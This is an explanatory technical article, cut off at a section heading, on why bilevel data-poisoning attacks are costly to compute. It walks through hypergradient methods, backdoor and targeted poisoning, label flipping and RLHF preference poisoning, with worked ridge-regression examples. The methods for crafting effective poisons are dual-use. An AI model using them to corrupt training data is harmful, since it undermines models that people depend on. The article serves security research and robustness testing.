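# Bilevel data poisoning: why it is expensive to compute, and whether faster solvers would make attacks stronger

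## What is bilevel data poisoning, and why would a faster solver matter?

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. These models learn from examples. A spam filter learns from emails marked as spam or legitimate, and an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. Organisations often gather examples from the web, their users or outside vendors, because collecting and labelling data under controlled conditions is slow and expensive. Anyone who can add examples to the training data can influence the model without access to the computers that train it.

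Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, imagine a company that wants a rival's promotional emails to disappear. It floods a customer's inbox with spam that also contains the rival's name. The customer's spam filter trains on these messages, learns to associate the name with spam, and starts sending the rival's genuine emails to the spam folder. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe a broader attack on the filter SpamBayes, in which messages labelled as spam contained many words from legitimate mail. This raised the spam score of legitimate mail in general.

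Poison of this sort takes little computation. But if an attacker can place only a few examples, finding the ones that do the most damage means solving a *bilevel* optimisation problem, which is one optimisation problem nested inside another. This takes a great deal of computation for large models. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) expected that solving the bilevel problem would make attacks more effective and stealthier.

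### The bilevel problem

An attacker cannot judge a candidate poison by looking at it. What matters is the model that would come out of training on it. In the notation of Cinà and colleagues, without their symbol for the model's architecture, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta},\, \theta).$$

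The right-hand part, the *inner problem*, is ordinary training. The attacker controls a set of examples $\mathcal{D}_p$ and makes changes $\delta$ to them, which produces the poison $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$. The victim, unaware of this, trains on the poison together with the clean training data $\mathcal{D}$. Training means adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$ (in a neural network, the weights of its connections) until the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of how badly the model fits the data, is as low as possible. The final parameters are $\theta^\star$.

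The left-hand part is the *outer problem*. $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of clean validation examples that the attacker keeps out of training to measure the damage. $L$ is the trained model's loss on them, which the attacker wants to be high. $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. For images, it usually limits how much an altered image may differ from the original. This limit and the number of examples in $\mathcal{D}_p$ make up the poisoning budget.

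The poison $\delta$ affects the outer loss on the validation data only through $\theta^\star$, as *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) explains. Most of the difficulty comes from this indirect dependence. Evaluating one value of $\delta$ without approximation requires training a model. Improving $\delta$ step by step requires the *hypergradient*, the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to the poison, taken through training. It gives the direction in which to change each pixel of a poison so that the model trained on it does worse.

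The problem is also difficult because its two levels conflict. Training lowers the loss on data from the same distribution on which the attacker wants the loss to be high. Another difficulty is that training may have more than one solution, which is why $\in$ appears before $\arg\min$. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that the attacker must therefore evaluate the outer loss at the exact solution that the inner optimisation found. A neural network can reach different solutions from different random starting points, so the victim's solution may differ from the attacker's.

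### Three goals, one inner problem

The formula above describes an *indiscriminate attack*, which lowers a model's accuracy in general. A *targeted attack* changes the model's output on particular chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. The inner problem stays exactly as it was, and the outer problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^\star) + L(\mathcal{V}_t, \theta^\star),$$

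where $\mathcal{V}_t$ contains the target inputs with the labels that the attacker would like the model to give them. If the target is a photograph of one particular stop sign, its label in $\mathcal{V}_t$ might be "speed limit". Lowering the second term drives the model towards that mistake. Lowering the first keeps the model accurate on everything else, so that the victim sees nothing wrong in routine testing.

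Other authors write this more compactly. Goldblum and colleagues keep only the term for the target image. In Muñoz-González and colleagues' version, the attacker puts wrong labels on the validation examples it wants the model to get wrong, leaves true labels on the others, and minimises the loss on the whole set. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also gets from the indiscriminate to the targeted case by replacing only the outer objective.

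A *backdoor attack* makes the model misbehave only when a trigger is present in the input. In a 2017 demonstration, the trigger was a small yellow sticker that made a traffic-sign classifier classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The formula changes only in that the inputs in $\mathcal{V}_t$ are validation examples with the trigger added. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the inputs the finished model receives. The trigger may be a fixed pattern, or the attacker may optimise it before training as part of the same problem.

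All these attacks share an inner problem, so they all need the compute it takes to solve it. A method that could differentiate through training with little compute would help all of them, which is partly why researchers have focused on the solver rather than on any single attack.

### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

The difficulty of the problem and the usefulness of a solution depend on how the victim trains. In *training from scratch*, the victim starts from random parameters and fits the whole model to the collected data. In *fine-tuning*, the victim takes a model that someone else has trained and adapts it with a smaller dataset. In the version of fine-tuning that Cinà and colleagues define, the victim freezes most of the downloaded model, uses it to convert images into numerical features, and trains only a classifier on those features. This helps the attacker,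 who can run the same converter if it is a standard public model and see where each poison will land among the features. When the victim trains from scratch, the features do not exist until training produces them, and the poison itself helps shape them.

Researchers first studied backdoors in another setting, where the victim outsources the whole training process to a firm that is itself the attacker. This attacker can alter the training procedure as well as the data, so a successful attack is weaker evidence of what poisoned data can do by itself.

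Attacks differ just as widely in how much they change the training data. Cinà and colleagues describe two lines of work on indiscriminate attacks. In one, the attacker changes a small fraction of the training set heavily, and in the other, the attacker changes nearly every example slightly. The second line has produced attacks on deep neural networks, but they consider its assumption very demanding, because few attackers could control most of a dataset that many people contributed to. They left open whether indiscriminate poisoning could seriously harm deep networks under practical conditions.

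Mislabelled poison is likely to be caught where people or automated checks vet the labels. *Clean-label* poisons are meant to avoid this by keeping labels that look right to a human inspector. For example, an attacker might alter a picture labelled "dog" so slightly that it still looks like a dog. However, Goldblum and colleagues say that many attacks described as clean-label allow changes so large that the images look corrupted.

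Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. An attacker with complete knowledge has the victim's training data, model architecture and training algorithm, and can write down the inner problem exactly as the victim will solve it. Muñoz-González and colleagues grant that this may not be realistic but defend it as a worst case, which shows how far a system's performance could fall. An attacker who knows less uses similar data or a similar kind of model to build a *surrogate model*, then computes the poison on the surrogate, hoping it will also work on the real model. A poison's *transfer* is its success on a model or training procedure other than the one it was computed on.

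Cinà and colleagues point out that several targeted attacks optimise the poison against the same image that the experimenters then use to test it. This gives the attacker an advantage they may not have in practice. An attacker who wants a camera to misread a real road sign does not know in advance what the light and angle will be, and a poison fitted to one photograph may fail on another.

### The conjecture and the reasons for it

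Cinà and colleagues name unrealistic assumptions about the attacker, like those just described, and computational complexity as two obstacles to progress in research on poisoning attacks. The standard way of computing the hypergradient requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every model parameter. They judged this infeasible for modern networks, even with the known ways of speeding it up. Solving this problem, they wrote, is "expected to improve the effectiveness of the attack and its stealthiness against defenses".

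They support this expectation with two observations. First, they judge that attacks derived from the bilevel problem were the only effective ones when the victim trains from scratch. The main alternative that needs less computation makes poisons resemble the target in the model's internal features, and it fails once training changes those features. Second, backdoor attacks inspired by the bilevel problem were more effective than other backdoor attacks and worked better against existing defences. They cite three papers for this second observation.

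Both observations compare bilevel attacks with other kinds of attack, but the value of a better solver depends on how much stronger a bilevel attack becomes when its problem is solved well rather than badly. The backdoor evidence is also weakened because two of the three attacks (LIRA, and one by Nguyen and Tran) assume, by the survey's classification, an attacker who runs the training process, so some of their strength may come from that privilege. Only the attack by Souri and colleagues works through the data alone. A good record against defences is weak evidence of stealth when few defences have been tried. The survey found just one tried against targeted bilevel attacks, one against bilevel backdoors with a patch as trigger, and none against indiscriminate clean-label bilevel attacks.

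Cinà and colleagues propose borrowing solvers from other branches of machine learning that have bilevel problems. In *hyperparameter optimisation*, engineers look for the settings of a training procedure, such as the strength of a penalty on large parameters, that lead to the best trained model. *Meta-learning* tunes the learning process itself, for instance so that a model can learn a new task from a handful of examples. Both have to judge a choice by the model that training produces from it. Their solvers can be applied to poisoning if the poisons are treated as hyperparameters that the attacker controls. Muñoz-González and colleagues had already done this in 2017 with a technique from hyperparameter optimisation, and the survey mentions other methods that nobody had yet tried, including some that don't use gradients, such as random search and evolutionary algorithms.

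Designers of general-purpose solvers have also used poisoning as a test problem. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) tested its solver on poisoning, cleaning noisy data, and learning from few examples. Goldblum and colleagues had listed faster poisoning for training from scratch as an open problem before the survey appeared.

Security researchers say they want stronger attacks so that they can fairly test how robust models are. A model that withstands a weak attack may still fail against a strong one, and Cinà and colleagues argue that nobody can properly evaluate robustness at an industrial scale without effective and scalable attacks. Whichever way the conjecture turns out, a tester who knows that the solver was crude can infer little about the model from a failed attack.

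### Three claims inside the conjecture

The expectation is a single sentence, but it contains claims that could be true or false independently of each other.

One claim is that a better solver would make each poison do more damage. A better solution of the outer problem is, by definition, one with a higher value of the attacker's objective, but the formula measures that objective on the attacker's surrogate model. Damage to the victim also depends on how well the poison transfers from the surrogate to the victim's model.

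Another is about stealth, meaning how hard the poison is to notice, whether by people, by statistical filters or from the model's behaviour. The link to the solver is looser here, because a solver only optimizes the objective within the limits set by $\Delta$. If neither accounts for detectability, a better solver need not make the poison harder to notice. Cinà and colleagues describe a trade-off in which smaller changes get past filters more easily but affect the classifier less. A better solver might improve that trade-off, so that an attacker could do the same damage with fewer or fainter changes, or more damage with changes as visible as before.

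The remaining claim is that both effects hold for models as people train them now. The survey dealt mostly with image classifiers. Large language models are trained in several stages, which Zhao and colleagues list as pre-training on web text, fine-tuning for particular fields, instruction tuning and alignment with human preferences. Each stage can take in poisoned data. Even the results for image classifiers call for caution, because Goldblum and colleagues report a benchmark in which many attacks performed worse than originally reported when the architecture, the optimiser or the random alterations to training images differed from those in the original experiments.

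### A faster solver and a more accurate one

A better solver can be faster, reaching the same answer with less computation, or more accurate, reaching a better answer. The survey's argument moves from speed to accuracy with little comment, and a result from the theory of bilevel optimisation shows how the two differ.

*Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022), which uses data poisoning as one of its test problems, analyses a solver that improves the outer variable (here the poison) in $S$ successive updates, each based on an estimated hypergradient. Suppose the task is to minimise; an attacker who maximises only flips the sign. With a suitably small step size $\alpha$, the paper proves that

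$$\text{average squared gradient} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{8\,\Delta_f}{S} + \frac{10}{L_f} \times \text{average squared error of the hypergradient}\right).$$

The gradient on the left, adjusted for the limits on the poison, is zero where no small change to the poison would help any more, so a low value means that the solver has nearly settled. $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the starting value of the objective and the best possible one, and $L_f$ is a constant that describes how sharply the gradient can change. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the number of updates grows, so a solver that makes more updates per hour reduces it faster. The second term does not depend on the number of updates. If every hypergradient has the same error, the bound never falls below a fixed value, however long the solver runs.

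Lowering the floor takes more computation. In the same analysis, the squared error of a hypergradient falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps used to estimate it. Halving this error takes about twice the work per update. For the whole procedure, the number of data samples needed to bring the squared gradient below a tolerance $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance can require four times as many samples.

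A faster solver can thus lead to more accurate hypergradients if computation was the attacker's main constraint and the attacker uses the savings to improve them. The savings can also be used in other ways. MetaPoison, an attack from 2020, computes its poisons against a collection of surrogate models at different stages of training so that they transfer better, which requires many GPUs according to Goldblum and colleagues. A faster solver would reduce the computation this takes without making any single hypergradient more accurate. Some methods are fast because they accept a cruder estimate of the hypergradient, which raises the lowest error they can reach.

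The guarantee assumes that the inner problem has a single solution to which training reliably converges. This is true of suitably penalised linear models but generally not of deep networks. Even when the assumption holds, the solver is only guaranteed to reach a point where small changes to the poison no longer help, which may be far from the best poison overall. The theorem also covers only the inner problem the attacker wrote down. A victim who uses another architecture, or just a different random start, solves a different problem, where a highly accurate answer to the attacker's version may be no better than a rough one.

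## Why is the exact problem so expensive to solve?

Two methods compute the hypergradient exactly. *Implicit differentiation* relies on a condition that every fully trained model satisfies, and in its simplest form it needs a matrix far too large to store for a modern network. *Unrolling* differentiates backwards through the training steps, and it needs every state the model passed through during training. Both methods are simple enough to check by hand on a model with a single parameter.

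### A model with one parameter

Ridge regression fits a line to data while penalising steep slopes. Take a line through the origin, so that the model predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$ and the slope $\theta$ is its only parameter. The clean training data are the points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The attacker adds one poison at $x=1$ and chooses its label $y$. With half the squared error as the loss and a penalty of weight 1, the training loss is

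$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac12(2\theta-2)^2 + \tfrac12(\theta-y)^2 + \tfrac12\theta^2.$$

Its derivative in $\theta$ is $7\theta-(5+y)$. Training ends where this is zero, at $\theta^\star=(5+y)/7$, so raising the poison's label by 1 raises the trained slope by $1/7$.

Suppose the attacker measures the damage on one validation point, $(1,1)$, with the loss $L=\tfrac12(\theta^\star-1)^2$. If the label is $y=-2$, the trained slope is $3/7$ and the validation loss is $8/49$, or about 0.16. The derivative of $L$ with respect to the slope is $\theta^\star-1=-4/7$. Multiplying this by $1/7$, the derivative of the slope with respect to the label, gives the hypergradient, $-4/49$. Because the hypergradient is negative, the attacker can increase the loss by lowering the label further.

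This was easy because there is a formula for $\theta^\star$. Most models have no such formula, so the attacker must find the derivative of $\theta^\star$ some other way.

### Implicit differentiation

The derivation that Muñoz-González and colleagues give starts from the end of training. If training has fully converged, the gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\delta,\theta^\star(\delta)) = 0.$$

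This stays true when the attacker changes the poison $\delta$ and the victim retrains, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\delta$ must also be zero. The poison affects that side directly, because it is part of the training data, and indirectly, because it moves $\theta^\star$. The two effects have to cancel:

$$\nabla_\delta\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\delta}\right)^{\!\top} H = 0.$$

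Here $H=\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. If $H$ has an inverse, the equation can be solved for the unknown derivative:

$$\left(\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\delta}\right)^{\!\top} = -\left(\nabla_\delta\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\right) H^{-1}.$$

The chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

$$\nabla_\delta L = -\left(\nabla_\delta\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\right) H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L.$$

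The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $\nabla_\theta L$ shows which changes to the parameters would raise the validation loss. $H^{-1}$ converts a push on the parameters into the distance they would move before training settled again, which is longer where the training loss curves less. The mixed derivative $\nabla_\delta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ measures how hard each change to the poison pushes on each parameter. In the ridge example, $H$ is 7, the mixed derivative is $-1$ and $\nabla_\theta L$ is $-4/7$, so the formula gives $-4/49$, as before.

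With one parameter, inverting the Hessian means dividing by 7. With $p$ parameters, according to Muñoz-González and colleagues, computing and inverting it takes $O(p^3)$ time and $O(p^2)$ memory, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the time by eight and the memory by four. A network with 10 million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries. Storing them at 4 bytes each takes about 400 terabytes, or half that if the attacker exploits the matrix's symmetry. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of $10^{21}$ operations, or about twelve days on a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. The attacker needs this inversion to compute a single hypergradient, which is used to make one small improvement to the poison.

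### Working without the matrix

Nobody has to build this matrix, though. The hypergradient contains $H^{-1}$ only as part of the product $v = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$, which is a list of $p$ numbers. The attacker can find $v$ by solving the linear system $Hv=\nabla_\theta L$, and there are ways to solve such a system using only products of $H$ with a vector. Each product comes from two ordinary gradients. For any vector $z$ and a very small number $h$,

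$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta^\star+hz)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta^\star)}{h}.$$

In the ridge example, moving the slope by $h$ changes the gradient by $7h$, and dividing by $h$ recovers the 7. For the network with 10 million parameters, computing a product of this kind requires storing a few lists of 10 million numbers, at 40 megabytes each, instead of a 400-terabyte matrix.

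*Conjugate gradient* is the usual method for solving the system. It starts with a guess for $v$, computes how far $Hv$ is from $\nabla_\theta L$, and repeatedly corrects the guess in directions that do not undo earlier corrections. Each correction takes one Hessian-vector product. In exact arithmetic the method needs at most $p$ corrections, which is one for the ridge example and could be 10 million for the network. In practice people stop much earlier and accept an approximate $v$. The number of corrections needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature of the training loss, and this ratio can be very large in a deep network. The method also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is true of ridge regression but often false when someone stops training a network.

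The memory problem is gone, but much of the computation remains, because every Hessian-vector product on the full training loss requires a pass over the whole training set. The attacker also has to train the model to convergence, because the derivation sets the gradient of the training loss to zero. If the attacker stops training the ridge model after two steps of gradient descent, the slope is 0.39 instead of $3/7\approx0.43$, and the formula gives a hypergradient about 7% too large. The error is mild because the Hessian of this model is 7 at every slope. In a neural network, the Hessian and the mixed derivative vary with the weights, so incomplete training puts errors into all three factors. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that the approach was impractical for deep networks, partly because training them precisely enough would take too much computation.

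### Unrolling the whole of training

Unrolling does not require training to converge. It treats the training run as one long calculation, in which each step turns the current parameters into slightly better ones, and differentiates that calculation. Gradient descent on the ridge example, starting from a slope of 0 with a step size of 0.1, repeats the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 0.1\,(7\theta_t-5-y) = 0.3\,\theta_t + 0.1\,(5+y).$$

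Differentiating both sides with respect to $y$ shows that every step multiplies the existing derivative by 0.3 and adds 0.1. The derivative starts at 0, because the starting slope does not depend on the poison, and becomes 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139. After $K$ steps it is

$$\frac{d\theta_K}{dy}=\frac{1-0.3^K}{7},$$

which approaches the $1/7$ that implicit differentiation gives for a fully trained model. If the victim really does stop after two steps, 0.13 is the right value and $1/7$ is wrong. Unrolling gives the derivative of the run that took place, whether or not it converged.

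The estimate gets within 0.3% of $1/7$ in only five steps because the curvature in this example is steep. Each step of size 0.1 multiplies a parameter's error by $1-0.1c$, where $c$ is the parameter's curvature. If the model had a second parameter, independent of the slope, with a curvature of 0.1 (which would require a weaker penalty), its error would shrink by only 1% per step.

| Steps unrolled | Share of the final derivative, curvature 7 | Share of the final derivative, curvature 0.1 |
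|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 4.9% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 9.6% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 600 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The flat direction needs about 600 steps to reach the accuracy that the steep one reaches in five. Larger steps help only a little, because gradient descent on the steep parameter diverges once the step size exceeds $2/7$. Flat directions also matter a lot to an attacker. A poison that pushes equally hard on both parameters eventually moves the flat one 70 times as far, so an estimate taken after a few steps misses most of the poison's effect.

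The calculation above carried the derivative forwards alongside training. This is impractical for a network because it requires tracking how every parameter responds to every number in the poison. For 10 million parameters and one colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 30 billion numbers. Working backwards takes much less computation. The attacker first trains the model and computes how the validation loss responds to the final parameters. The attacker then goes back through the training steps one at a time, adding up how much the poison contributed at each step and working out how the loss responds to the parameters one step earlier. In the ridge example, this gives the same sum, $0.1+0.03+0.009+\dots$, while carrying only one number per parameter. Each backward step uses Hessian-vector products and takes a few times as long as a training step, so the time to compute one hypergradient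 grows in proportion to the length of training.

Memory becomes the obstacle instead. In a neural network, the second derivatives at each step depend on the parameters at that step, so the backward pass needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order. For the network with 10 million parameters, storing them takes 40 megabytes per step, or 400 gigabytes for a run of 10,000 steps, not counting the intermediate results within each step.

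Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this storage with the technique they borrowed from hyperparameter optimisation, in which the attacker keeps only the final parameters and recovers the earlier ones by running the updates in reverse. Reversing the updates can amplify rounding errors, as the ridge example shows. Each training step shrinks the distance to the final slope to 0.3 of what it was, so undoing a step multiplies that distance, and any rounding error in it, by about 3.3. Twenty reversed steps multiply a rounding error by about 30 billion, so a computer that keeps seven significant digits cannot recover the starting point. Later methods differentiate through only the last part of training, or store some of the states and recompute the others.

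### What an exact hypergradient leaves unsolved

The problem would still be hard if the attacker could compute the hypergradient exactly and instantly. The hypergradient only describes the effect of small changes to the poison, so following it uphill can lead to a local maximum that isn't the best poison. Suppose the attacker in the ridge example may choose any label between $-2$ and 4. The trained slope equals the correct value of 1 when $y=2$, so moving the label away from 2 in either direction raises the validation loss. An attacker who starts at $y=3$ follows the hypergradient up to $y=4$ and stops there, where the loss is $2/49$. The loss is four times as high at the best label, $-2$, but moving there gradually from $y=3$ would first lower the loss.

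Changing a poison also changes the inner problem. The hypergradient at $y=-2$ is calculated for the model trained with that label, so after changing the label, the attacker must retrain the model and calculate a new hypergradient. The algorithm that Muñoz-González and colleagues describe trains the model, updates one poison, brings it back within the allowed limits if necessary, and repeats until the gain is negligible. With several poisons, it updates each in turn while keeping the others fixed, and makes several passes through the set because the best form of one poison depends on the rest. With 100 poisons, ten updates for each and three passes, it would train the model 3,000 times. Updating all the poisons together reduces the number of training runs, but the attacker still has to retrain the model, or at least train it further, after each update.

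The inner problem may also have more than one solution. If we copy the input in the ridge example into a second feature with its own slope and remove the penalty, training determines only the sum of the two slopes. With $y=-2$ the sum is 0.5, and slopes of 0.5 and 0 fit the training data exactly as well as slopes of 5 and $-4.5$. These models make different predictions on a validation point where the two features differ, so the damage depends on which solution training finds as well as on the poison. The Hessian then has no inverse, so implicit differentiation fails.

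Solla and Royset (2026) study inner problems that may have such ties in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*. "Optimistic" means that ties are broken in favour of the outer problem, so the victim's training is assumed to produce whichever tied model best suits the attacker. Even under this assumption, they note, the attacker's objective can jump as the poison changes, and where it varies smoothly, finding a point where its gradient is zero can still be intractable.

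Deep networks have many separate minima as well as ties. The minimum that a training run approaches depends on the random start, the order of the examples and, often, random alterations to the training images. A hypergradient taken through one run is exact only for that run. Averaging over several runs gives a better estimate of what the victim's training will produce, but it multiplies the computation by the number of runs.

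### Choosing which labels to flip

Some attackers can change only labels and must choose which ones to flip. In a two-class problem, a label has no intermediate values for a gradient method to step through, so even an exact hypergradient does not directly show which labels to flip. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) also formulates this choice as a bilevel problem, in which the attacker picks a fixed number of training examples so that the model trained with their labels flipped best serves the attacker's goal.

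Trying every combination is infeasible because there are about $3\times10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 examples out of 1,000, and each would require training a model. Cinà and colleagues report that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the dataset's size. They also cite evidence that random flips can be far less effective than the best ones. *Label Sanitization* therefore uses a greedy method. It tests each available flip by training a model, keeps the one that raises the validation error most, and repeats the search with that flip in place. If every example is a candidate, choosing 20 out of 1,000 takes 19,810 training runs, and the search may still miss flips that have little effect individually but a large effect together.

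Even finding out whether an attack is possible can be hard. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers data in which people have marked which of two answers they prefer. Such data is used to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the paper's formulation, each preference the attacker flips contributes a fixed vector, and the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up, exactly or nearly, to a target. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general. The paper avoids this decision problem by assuming that a set exists and then searching for it.

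The problem is hard because of how the flips combine. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) includes an easier special case, in which each flip narrows the gap between the scores of two classes by a fixed amount, whatever else the attacker flips. The attacker can then find the smallest successful attack by sorting the flips by effect and taking the largest ones until the gap closes. No smaller set could work, because the same number of flips from the top of the list would have at least as large a total effect, and those did not close the gap. Sorting works here because the effects are single numbers that add up. It fails when the effects are vectors whose sum has to match a target in many dimensions, or when retraining makes the effect of one flip depend on the others.

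### Small models that come close to an exact solution

The first bilevel attacks targeted models for which the derivation above holds exactly. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked *support vector machines*, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Training such a model is a convex problem, so any point that satisfies the optimality conditions is a best solution, and a solver can find one accurately. The three researchers differentiated these conditions to get the hypergradient and moved the poison along it until the validation error stopped rising. Others did the same for more convex models, including ridge and logistic regression. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, every bilevel attack before theirs in 2017 targeted a model with a convex training problem.

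These attacks compute the hypergradient accurately but follow it to a local optimum, like the attacker who got stuck at $y=4$. To find the best poison overall, or to prove that a given poison is the best, researchers turn the two-level problem into a single-level one. They replace training with its optimality condition and treat the model's parameters as extra unknowns. The ridge attacker would maximise $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ over both $y$ and $\theta$, subject to $7\theta=5+y$. This reformulation is exact as long as the inner problem has only one solution.

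This particular problem is trivial because its constraint is linear. If the attacker may also choose the poison's position $x$, the constraint becomes

$$6\theta - 5 + x^2\theta - xy = 0,$$

which multiplies unknowns together. Products like these make the problem non-convex, so it can have many local optima. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, run into products of two and three unknowns for the same reason. In their version, some features are categories such as a product type, which adds yes-or-no decisions to the problem. They worked out limits on the model's parameters to help the solver, but could prove optimality only for toy examples, and turned to a heuristic for anything larger.

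Solla and Royset look only for a local solution, which they can find quickly. They poison elastic-net regression, a relative of ridge regression with an extra penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which is not differentiable everywhere. The model had 50 coefficients and 100 training points. The attacker could shift every training point's target value by a small amount, with the total change limited to about 3% of the size of the original values. On a laptop, their algorithm took 34.3 seconds and roughly doubled the validation error, from 8.48 to 16.8, on average over five datasets. A random search through 2,000 allowed poisons took 26.2 seconds and raised it to 11.3.

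The theory calls for 101 sampled gradients per step in this problem, but the algorithm did equally well with only five, reaching an error of 17.0 in 2.9 seconds. The paper's theorem guarantees that, under certain conditions on the inner problem, the algorithm approaches points where small changes no longer improve the solution. In another of the paper's experiments, on choosing penalty weights, a closely related algorithm sometimes stopped at solutions more than 20% worse than those from a simple grid search.

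Researchers usually don't know how far such local solutions are from the best possible attack. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, measured this gap for logistic regression, which predicts the probability that an input belongs to one of two classes. They used eight datasets, on subjects such as breast cancer diagnosis, forged banknotes and spam, and the models had between 5 and 58 coefficients to fit. The attacker added poisoned examples equal to 5% to 20% of the training set. The labels of these examples were fixed in advance, and the attacker chose their features to raise the model's loss on the clean training data.

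A local solver found strong attacks quickly. Run from five random starting points, it took less than a second on average for every dataset except the spam data, where it took between 8 and 68 seconds. With 5% poison, accuracy on unseen spam data fell by 26 percentage points. On the banknote data it fell by 13 points with 5% poison and 29 points with 20%.

Proving that an attack was the best possible was much harder. To do this, Moreira Costa and colleagues used a solver that repeatedly divides the range of possible solutions into smaller regions. In each region, it replaces the difficult constraints with easier, looser ones to get an upper limit on the loss there, and it discards regions whose limit is below the best attack found so far. Logistic regression is hard for this method to handle because its optimality condition contains an S-shaped function as well as products of unknowns. Moreira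 Costa and colleagues found an equivalent form of the problem that has no S-shaped function and is non-convex only because of products of two unknowns.

The new form gave tighter limits, but none of the 128 runs proved within an hour that an attack was optimal, even on the data with only five coefficients. Preprocessing narrowed the range of each model's coefficients to between 18% and 67% of its original width, but barely narrowed the ranges of the variables that describe the poison. The remaining looseness was in the products involving the poison.

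The limits still show the most a better solver could add. For the spam data with 5% poison, no attack within the rules could raise the loss more than about 6% above what the best attack found achieved, apart from small numerical tolerances. For the breast cancer data with the same share of poison, the limit was 62% above the best attack found. Much stronger attacks may exist in that case, or the limit may just be loose.

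A higher loss did not always mean more mistakes, either. When the share of poison in the spam data rose from 5% to 20%, the attacker's objective, which was the loss on the training data, rose from about 908 to 998, but the fall in accuracy grew only from 26.0 to 26.7 percentage points. This loss rises as the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers, even when it gets no more answers wrong.

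## How have researchers approximated the gradient through training?

Every practical solver replaces part of the exact calculation with something that takes less time or memory. Some look only a few training steps ahead. Others keep the implicit differentiation formula but simplify the Hessian, and still others rearrange the problem to avoid second derivatives. Most of the poisoning experiments with these solvers date from 2017 to 2022 and used image classifiers that are small by current standards. The main comparison from 2026 also used small image classifiers.

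### Running training in reverse

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues were the first to compute poisons through every layer of a neural network. Their method, *back-gradient optimisation*, unrolls training by undoing the updates instead of storing them, so it needs memory for only a few copies of the model.

The method saves time mainly because the attacker trains the surrogate for a small number of steps, $T$, and differentiates through only those steps. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 200 steps for a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, and 60 to 100 for linear classifiers. A victim would normally train for longer, so the attacker computes the poison's effect on a model that is only partly trained.

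The reversal is also approximate. Undoing a step of gradient descent exactly requires the gradient at the earlier parameters, which the attacker has discarded, so the published algorithm uses the gradient at the later parameters. This approximation is good when each step changes the gradient very little. In the ridge example with $y=-2$ and a step size of 0.1, the first training step moves the slope from 0 to 0.3, and the reversed step takes it back only to 0.21. With a step size of 0.01, the slope moves from 0 to 0.03 and returns to 0.002.

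The attack worked on small models with small training sets. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained spam filters on 100 emails and let the attacker control up to 15% of the training data. The error rate rose to as much as 30% for the linear filters and 25% for the small neural network. On 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, poisoning less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error rate of logistic regression.

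Muñoz-González and colleagues tested only one deeper model, a convolutional network (the usual kind for images) with more than 450,000 parameters. Ten poisons among 1,000 training images barely changed its error rate. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error rate of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. They suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, but a weak solver could also explain the result.

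Five years later, Lu, Kamath and Yu ran the same code on the full MNIST training set, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data (*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, 2022). The attack on a convolutional network took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. The method optimises one poison at a time, so each of the 1,260 poisons (3% of 42,000 training images) took about 1.7 hours. Lu and colleagues also found that the attack weakened as the training set grew, even when the share of poison stayed the same. The early successes with 100 or 1,000 examples are therefore weak evidence that the attack works on larger datasets.

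### Looking two steps ahead

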